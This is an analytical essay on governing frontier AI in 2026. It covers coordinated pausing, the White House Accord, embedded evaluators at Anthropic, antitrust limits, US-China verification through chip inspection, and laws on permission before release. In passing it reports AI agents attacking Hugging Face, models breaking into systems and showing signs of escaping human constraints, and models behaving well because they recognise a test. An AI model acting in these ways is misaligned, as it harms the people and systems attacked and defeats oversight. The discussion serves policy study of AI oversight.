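If a company could gain $10 billion by breaking the agreement and had an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If inspectors caught only one breach in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion. In a winner-takes-all race, the gain may look so large that no fine would deter a company. Inspectors would then have to find the breach early enough for somebody to stop it.

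Suleyman said that AI companies had discussed outside evaluators for years, but that someone still had to find a neutral third party, define its work inside a company, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. Herrera noted that it was also unclear whether a pause would mean stopping certain work or only slowing it down.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out a more complete scheme three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

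1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

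The third step makes this different from an ordinary capability-gated commitment. A company that finds a danger and pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If its rivals have to pause too, finding a danger no longer puts it behind. Pausing still costs all of them money, so some of the temptation not to look remains.

Sharing the pause also means sharing the false alarms. If five companies each run a test that wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of testing is

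1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 percent

Companies that had to stop work needlessly in almost a quarter of rounds would soon leave the scheme. They could repeat a failed test before everyone paused, but that takes time, and a dangerous model would keep its abilities during the retest.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up the scheme. The loosest relies on voluntary pauses and public pressure. Developers could instead agree collectively to pause under stated conditions, or hire a single auditor to test all their models and pause if any model fails. The fourth option is a law requiring both the tests and the pauses. A single auditor would prevent companies from choosing tests of different difficulty, but everyone would then depend on that auditor's competence. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

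Something a little like the loosest version happened in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. But Anthropic was also responding to break-ins by its own models, and neither company had a rule for when to stop or how long to wait.

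### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, whose AI chief had called for coordination two weeks earlier, did not sign.

According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, the company's own controls should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth,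 an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers training, so the accord applies earlier than a promise about release would. The accord also makes it harder for an executive to ignore a known problem, because people outside management will hear of it. That is an improvement for a company that had no such committee or auditor.

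But the accord doesn't specify a capability at which a company must slow down, and it doesn't give anyone outside a company the power to stop a release. An auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can tell the board committee, whose members owe duties to the company. If the committee disagrees, the release can go ahead. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves.

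The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually produce a shared threshold. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into laws one day. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

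### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had proposed much more in his own plan, published earlier that month. In the first step, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

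| | Coordinated pausing | White House Accord | Amodei's September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | Failure on a set of tests | None | Limits on the rate of progress, with the details still open |
| Disclosure | Notice to other developers | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Incident reports by evaluators |
| Check | Each developer's tests, or one auditor for all | An outside auditor or evaluator | Evaluators working inside each company |
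| Consequence of a breach | Public pressure, the terms of an agreement, or the law | None stated | Depends on governments |

The plan is strongest on checking. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But unlike the evaluators, a bank supervisor works for an authority that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave.

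Limiting everyone's speed would also benefit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. However, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, even though their companies had less to gain from a rule that would help Anthropic stay ahead.

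### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluation of unreleased models began before Amodei's essay. In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, which assessed the risk that misaligned AI agents posed inside the companies. The four rivals accepted the same examiner, as the single-auditor version of coordinated pausing requires, but none of them had agreed to pause if another company's model did badly.

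Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedding gives evaluators additional access, letting them watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

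Then, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential information from the published reports, and the first results show how much difference these removals make.

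METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Embedded evaluation is meant to let an evaluator examine private evidence and publicly disagree with the company, as METR did over this threshold.

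Readers can't judge who was right, because they can't see most of the evidence. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could report the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. It also said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

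Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is sensible, because a report that helped rivals automate their research would defeat its own purpose. The redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each reason. In the spring pilot, METR had reported that no redactions mattered to its conclusions beyond those it disclosed. Evaluators have since gained deeper access, but the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

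Cotra considers this a serious problem because the science is young. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. An accountant can audit a company in private because accountants broadly agree on what correct accounts look like, but researchers who don't yet agree on methods need to see one another's evidence to find mistakes. A partial solution would be to let a second evaluator see everything METR saw and publish its own conclusion.

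The reports also came late. Just over sixteen weeks passed between 15 July and 5 November. At the pace that defines OpenAI's Critical level, a developer could produce about four generations of models in that time. Evaluators who now work inside Anthropic can raise concerns much sooner, but only with Anthropic.

### Who pays the examiner?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a good evaluator must, among other things, be independent, holding no shares in the company it examines and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for this standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion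 over five years in this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source exists yet.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

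Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That disagreement is some evidence that friendly relations haven't stopped METR from criticising the company, although METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the risk was low. The objection about lack of authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator whom a company can dismiss may hesitate to report the finding that would harm the company most, and stricter rules about friendships wouldn't change that.

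Every frontier company could pay for evaluations through a common fund, contributing in proportion to its spending on computing. If the fund's managers assigned the evaluators, no company could punish a critical report by hiring someone else. Evaluators could then report what they found without risking their income, though they would still have no power to stop a model.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

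Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether they do. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI first said they had violated company rules for handling such information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

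The three denied it a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides for the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

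OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, but it did not publish specifics.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can invite an evaluator in and still forbid its staff to share certain secrets. It also went on to name METR as one of its embedded evaluators in November, which counts against the idea that it wanted to shut METR out. But a company that wanted to discourage frank conversations could describe a dismissal in the same words.

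Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious. The letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), warned that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". A researcher who isn't sure which details are off limits will probably say less than the rules allow, and an evaluator can't tell what a silent employee would have said. To reduce the problem, companies could set the standards that Anthropic acknowledged were missing. They could agree with evaluators beforehand, in writing, on what staff may discuss, and let someone outside the chain of command decide disputed cases.

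### When is a joint slowdown illegal?

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If five carmakers agreed to delay their new models for a year, buyers would have to settle for older cars and the companies would save the cost of competing. An agreement to delay new AI models looks much the same to customers.

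A good motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court held that the law doesn't let competitors decide among themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could still argue that a particular safety standard makes the market work better, as shared technical standards often do, but a bare agreement to stop would be much harder to defend.

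On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies actually agreed. Companies can legally make similar decisions separately, even while watching each other closely, and can jointly ask the government for a law. But a chief executive who publicly says his company will slow down if its rivals do comes close to offering them such an agreement.

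Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. They can both be right, because they may have had different work in mind. OpenAI can improve its own containment or publish its test results without anyone's permission. A waiver matters more if companies want to discuss when they will train or release their next models. Amodei made a similar distinction in his essay, describing only "some forms of coordination" as legally challenging.

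The White House Accord doesn't remove the antitrust problem. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up prices, the Supreme Court held that the knowledge or tacit approval of government officials gave the companies no immunity. An administration that supports a slowdown could decline to prosecute, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that they may exchange incident reports and safety methods but not launch dates or prices. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, and it wouldn't give the largest companies legal protection that they could later use for other purposes. But it would probably not protect an agreement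 to stop training, the kind of coordination that would slow progress most. The legal risk is lowest when a law requires each company to slow down, because the companies then don't need an agreement with each other.

### A hotline and an essay in Qiushi

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, who are only months behind. The White House has moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, a small step that Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. He wants the United States to pursue more such cooperation while keeping its export controls on advanced chips.

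A hotline helps most after something has gone wrong. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. Each side also chooses what to report, and the hotline gives the other no way to check it.

Chinese officials seem to take the danger seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential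 risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay weakens the claim that China would never consider limits because it doesn't believe in the risk, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits. A country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. Chinese officials could likewise question Amodei's motives, since he calls for restraint and export controls in the same plan. Each side would want to verify the other's restraint itself.

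### Counting chips and inspecting training runs

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI development for inspectors to track at the source, because very few factories can make them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand advanced chips need about 150 megawatts, including cooling, which is roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Inspectors can therefore detect them from their power consumption and on satellite images. But satellite images don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

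Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. The design is meant to let developers keep their models and data confidential, because no country will accept inspections that expose its best laboratories' secrets to a rival.

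Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a secret training run uses a fraction f of a country's registered chips, and inspectors examine n chips at random. The arithmetic is the same as for a clean test record, so to keep the chance of missing the run completely down to 5 percent they need about

n ≈ 3/f

If a secret training run uses 1 percent of a country's chips, checking about 300 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run. A sample of that size would work about as well for a country with ten million chips as for one with a hundred thousand.

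The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete register and that nobody has tampered with the chips. Smuggled chips would not be on the register, so inspectors would never sample them. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a secret run needs each year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a run that needs 1 percent of the chips today will need about a ninth of that in two years, and inspectors will have to check 2,700 chips instead of 300.

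How much inspectors can verify also depends on what the countries agree to. Large training runs leave traces in chip and electricity use, which inspectors could use to check a limit on them. Herrera reports that Amodei would start with deals that benefit every country, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. That ban would be easier to sign but much harder to check, because a small team could break it with an existing model and a few computers. A ban on using AI to speed up AI research would be easier to check than the weapons ban but harder than the limit on training runs, because the research may need many chips but can look from outside like any other heavy use of a model.

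This is one reason to prefer limits that inspectors can measure. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and disagrees with Amodei about blocking a model that reaches a dangerous level without matching improvements in safety. To enforce such a block, inspectors would have to judge whether a safety case is good enough, and Chinese and American experts could easily disagree. With a cap, inspectors would measure computing power instead, although they would still have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same machines. A cap is also cruder, because it restricts careful and careless companies equally.

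### Is slowing down at home enough?

Amodei writes that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks of AI very small. American companies and lawmakers could make most of the choices in his November essay by themselves. He also wants talks with China, but writes little about them. Lifland takes him to mean that an American slowdown would probably be enough, and disagrees. The AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress. America's lead is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably require a deal with China.

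One of Amodei's strongest domestic proposals would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate is highly uncertain and assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. With a lead of six to twelve months, the United States could accept a delay of that size and stay ahead, but not a delay of five years.

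The two sides disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. If a few extra months would be enough to control the next models, the United States can take them without anyone else's agreement. If the work takes five years, a country that slows down alone will either fall behind or give up before finishing. Nobody has a reliable estimate. The failures of 2026 suggest that developers still have basic problems to solve, but AI may help solve them faster.

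Lifland supports Amodei's calls for embedded evaluators and compulsory testing, so they agree on much of what should happen first in the United States. Some of this work would also be useful in a later treaty with China, since methods for examining a training run without exposing its secrets could help inspectors from either country. The evaluators would be harder to use under a treaty, because the Chinese government is unlikely to trust the findings of a Californian nonprofit that works in Anthropic's offices by invitation.

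## Should governments decide what may be released?

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can release a model over their objections. A law could take that choice away from the company, but most laws on frontier models demand much less. Governments have adopted or discussed four kinds of duty for developers, from weakest to strongest:

- to publish a safety policy
- to follow the published policy
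- to let outsiders test a model before its release
- to get permission before release

If tests give an unclear result, as Anthropic's biology tests did, a developer that only has to submit to tests can still release the model, while one that needs permission has to wait until an official is satisfied. If the law only requires developers to publish and follow a policy, they decide for themselves, under rules they wrote.

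### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter lists loss of control among the four risks every signatory must assess.

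Signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. If it doesn't, they must add safeguards and reassess it, or restrict, withhold or recall it. The EU's AI Office oversees this capability-gated commitment. Signatories normally send it a report before release, but don't have to wait for an answer.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. But companies don't need permission before releasing a model, and withdrawing one does little once its weights are public.

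California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The policy must cover catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, the law requires it to do whatever its own policy promised. The developer may rewrite that policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

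The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| | Strongest duty | If the risk is unacceptable | Largest fine | Applies from |
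|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Signatories may not proceed; the Commission can order withdrawal | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Follow the published policy | Whatever the policy promises | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Follow the published policy | Whatever the policy promises | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
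| US executive order, June 2026 | None; testing is voluntary | No stated consequence | None | Framework completed in August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, while California's is about $1 million per violation. California's law therefore relies much more on publicity than on fines.

### Thirty days with the NSA

The US federal government has no comparable law. President Biden issued an order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as operators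 of critical infrastructure.

The order covers only hacking ability. Agencies were to design a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A model could be dangerous in biology, or prone to sabotage, without meeting that definition.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land (2026). Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves American medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order rule this out, because neither may be interpreted as creating a compulsory licence.

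The order therefore attaches no consequence to a bad result. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explains that officials could raise concerns with the developer privately, or use the time to prepare the government for the model. EY thinks a compulsory approval process would probably need an act of Congress, except for models that the government buys.

According to PPC Land, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to early access under deals announced in May. The administration finished the new framework at the start of August and invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about it. An official would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

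The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because attackers could use them and developers could train models to pass them. It is less clear why the rules on who takes part and what happens after a failure should be secret.

A month later, the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors because they don't depend on money from AI developers and many already have secure facilities. It also wants public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get a valuable head start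 with the best models.

### Microsoft and Anthropic ask for a veto

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft asked Congress for a much stronger measure, a law by mid-2027 that would let the government halt the release of any frontier model it considers too dangerous, according to Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describes the industry in Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026) as a system that nobody inside it controls or feels fully accountable for.

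Microsoft's accompanying paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), proposes compulsory government testing before release for models at the "true frontier". Legislators would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly strong measures. An agency could start by demanding more information or tests, then set conditions on how a company deploys the model, and if necessary restrict its computing power or put the work under stronger public control. Smaller steps are easier to use when the evidence is uncertain, whereas an official with only a veto has to choose between doing nothing and stopping a product worth billions, and may well do nothing.

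Smith also wants to bar private companies from AI applications designed to break encryption and from AI that improves itself autonomously with unlimited computing power. The paper's summary is more cautious and calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities.

Both bans would be difficult to write. The unreleased Claude models that found a new attack on encryption standards were general models, so a ban on applications designed for that purpose might not have covered them. The second ban would need to set a specific limit, because no company has unlimited computing power. Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory, which would make the government a developer as well as a regulator.

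Amodei had published his five principles for legislation eight days earlier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
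3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A waiting period limits how soon a much better model may help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle includes a power to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. A law that covered only releases would not have applied to the internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Microsoft proposes compulsory tests before release, but its proposed limits on autonomous AI research would also apply inside companies.

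Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough by itself. A court can make a company pay only after the harm has happened, and the company can't pay more than it owns.

OpenAI's proposed limits would require a lab to prove that its safeguards work before it builds a system past the next threshold. If a government judged the proof, its approval would amount to a licence to develop AI. If the labs judged one another, the arrangement would raise the same antitrust problem as any other agreement between competitors.

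China has something close to a permission rule for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many such services to the public. Those checks mostly concern what a chatbot says, including about politics, so they do little to prevent loss of control. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the chatbot rules do not.

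### Trump's position and the next Congress

Trump told reporters in September, when six AI companies signed the White House Accord, that the companies should police themselves. In his June order, he credited American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to burden the industry. The best argument for this view is that the companies understand their systems better than any official and can change a safeguard in days, while Congress takes years to change a law.

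Amodei replies that self-regulation fails if a single company defects, however careful the others are. The companies asking for regulation are also the ones that would have to obey it. They might expect to benefit from it, but the president already offers freedom from regulation to any company that wants only that.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects a presidential veto, which Congress can override only by a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of inaction and may cooperate.

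EY reports that a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Audits would replace many California and New York rules that are among the only binding American rules on frontier models. EY's summary does not mention a power to block a release.

### What medicines and aircraft have to prove

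People who want a permission rule often point to medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show, through well-controlled trials, that it is safe and works for a particular disease. Before 1962, the company could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress changed the law so that companies must wait for the FDA's approval. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data.

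The FDA also acts long before a drug goes on sale. A company has to submit its evidence 30 days before the first human trial, and the agency can stop the trial. The equivalent for AI is a check before employees start using a new model, as in Amodei's second principle.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to evidence. Drug trials test a stated use on people similar to the future patients, but a general-purpose model has no list of uses, and some users will deliberately look for ways to make it do harm. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom PPC Land cites, says a model may look unremarkable alone and become a powerful weapon once somebody connects it to other software. A model may also behave well during a test because it recognises the test, which a drug can't do.

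Rare harms may also be harder to manage with AI systems than with drugs. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain injury, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, by the 3/n rule. The FDA can accept this uncertainty because side effects appear one patient at a time, and it can withdraw the drug when they do. An AI system that escapes might cause most of its harm before anyone can withdraw it.

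Aircraft come closer to the problem of very rare disasters. A manufacturer has to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which American guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

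1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

Nobody can make this calculation for a neural network, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. A developer could make it for some of the barriers around a model, such as the switches that cut its network connection, but their failures would not be independent if the model was looking for weaknesses.

A government could require developers to prove that a system is safe before release, as regulators do in medicine and aviation, but it can't use the same kind of proof. It could still approve a narrow use, such as giving a model to vetted security teams for six months, and review the results before allowing more, since a safety case is easier to make for a use like that than for release to everyone.

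### Could officials judge a frontier model?

Any agency with this power would need people who understand frontier models, and the companies pay such people far more than governments do. The US government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce. According to PPC Land, Matthew Ferren, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that these cuts may explain the Treasury's large role in the June order. The Treasury is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff remain largely intact.

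Governments don't have to do all the work themselves. Amodei would let them license outside testers, and Microsoft suggests building on methods the industry already uses while officials keep the final decision. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can find problems worth knowing about, as it did when Astra got through the Zero Energy network.

Relying on the industry also has risks. American regulators left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. An agency that licenses testers needs enough experts of its own to notice when a tester is wrong.

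Even good testers would make many mistakes. Suppose an agency reviews 20 models in a year and one is truly dangerous. Its tests catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10 percent of the time. On average it would block 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70 percent of the blocked models would be safe. The agency could instead block only models that also failed a second, independent test of the same quality. Only about 23 percent of the blocked models would then be safe, but the dangerous model's chance of getting through would rise from 20 percent to 36 percent.

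These figures support responding to a first failure with temporary limits and more tests, as Microsoft proposes. They also mean companies will often have a fair complaint. Lifland doubts anybody can avoid disputed decisions while the science of risk assessment is so young. He still supports the power to block releases, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety.

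### Who could abuse the power to approve?

A narrow law can spare small companies most of the burden that Sacks objected to. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule for the most advanced models also falls hardest on whichever developer is ahead.

Voluntary testing has a competitive problem too. Craig McDonogh, an adviser quoted by PPC Land, expects companies that already test carefully to take part and receive a kind of government endorsement. Careless companies can decline without penalty. Compulsory tests would at least place some burden on both groups.

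Political abuse is a more serious danger. In February 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal court blocked the decision in March and ruled that it was retaliation against Anthropic for exercising its right to free speech. An administration with a veto over releases could pressure a company more quietly by finding that its next model needed further tests.

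Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would require at least written criteria, published reasons and a quick appeal. The June order's classified standard would make an appeal difficult, because a company would struggle to show that the NSA had treated it differently from its rivals.

But officials can already influence who gets a model without any such law. When the European Commission wanted access to Mythos, Anthropic said it needed the US government's permission, according to people who spoke to CNBC. The Commission eventually got its agreement. A statute with an appeal process would protect companies and courts better than private pressure does, provided the government stops applying that pressure.

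### Models that no American agency can stop

An American rule requiring permission before release would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. PPC Land reports that researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos's ability to find software flaws using open-weight systems, and that Chinese labs will not submit their models to the US government. American users could end up waiting for domestic products while unrestricted copies are available from abroad.

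Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing frontier development in the US would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. This works only while American companies lead. It also supports limits on training and internal use better than limits on release, because a company that keeps improving its models in private still has weights and research worth stealing.

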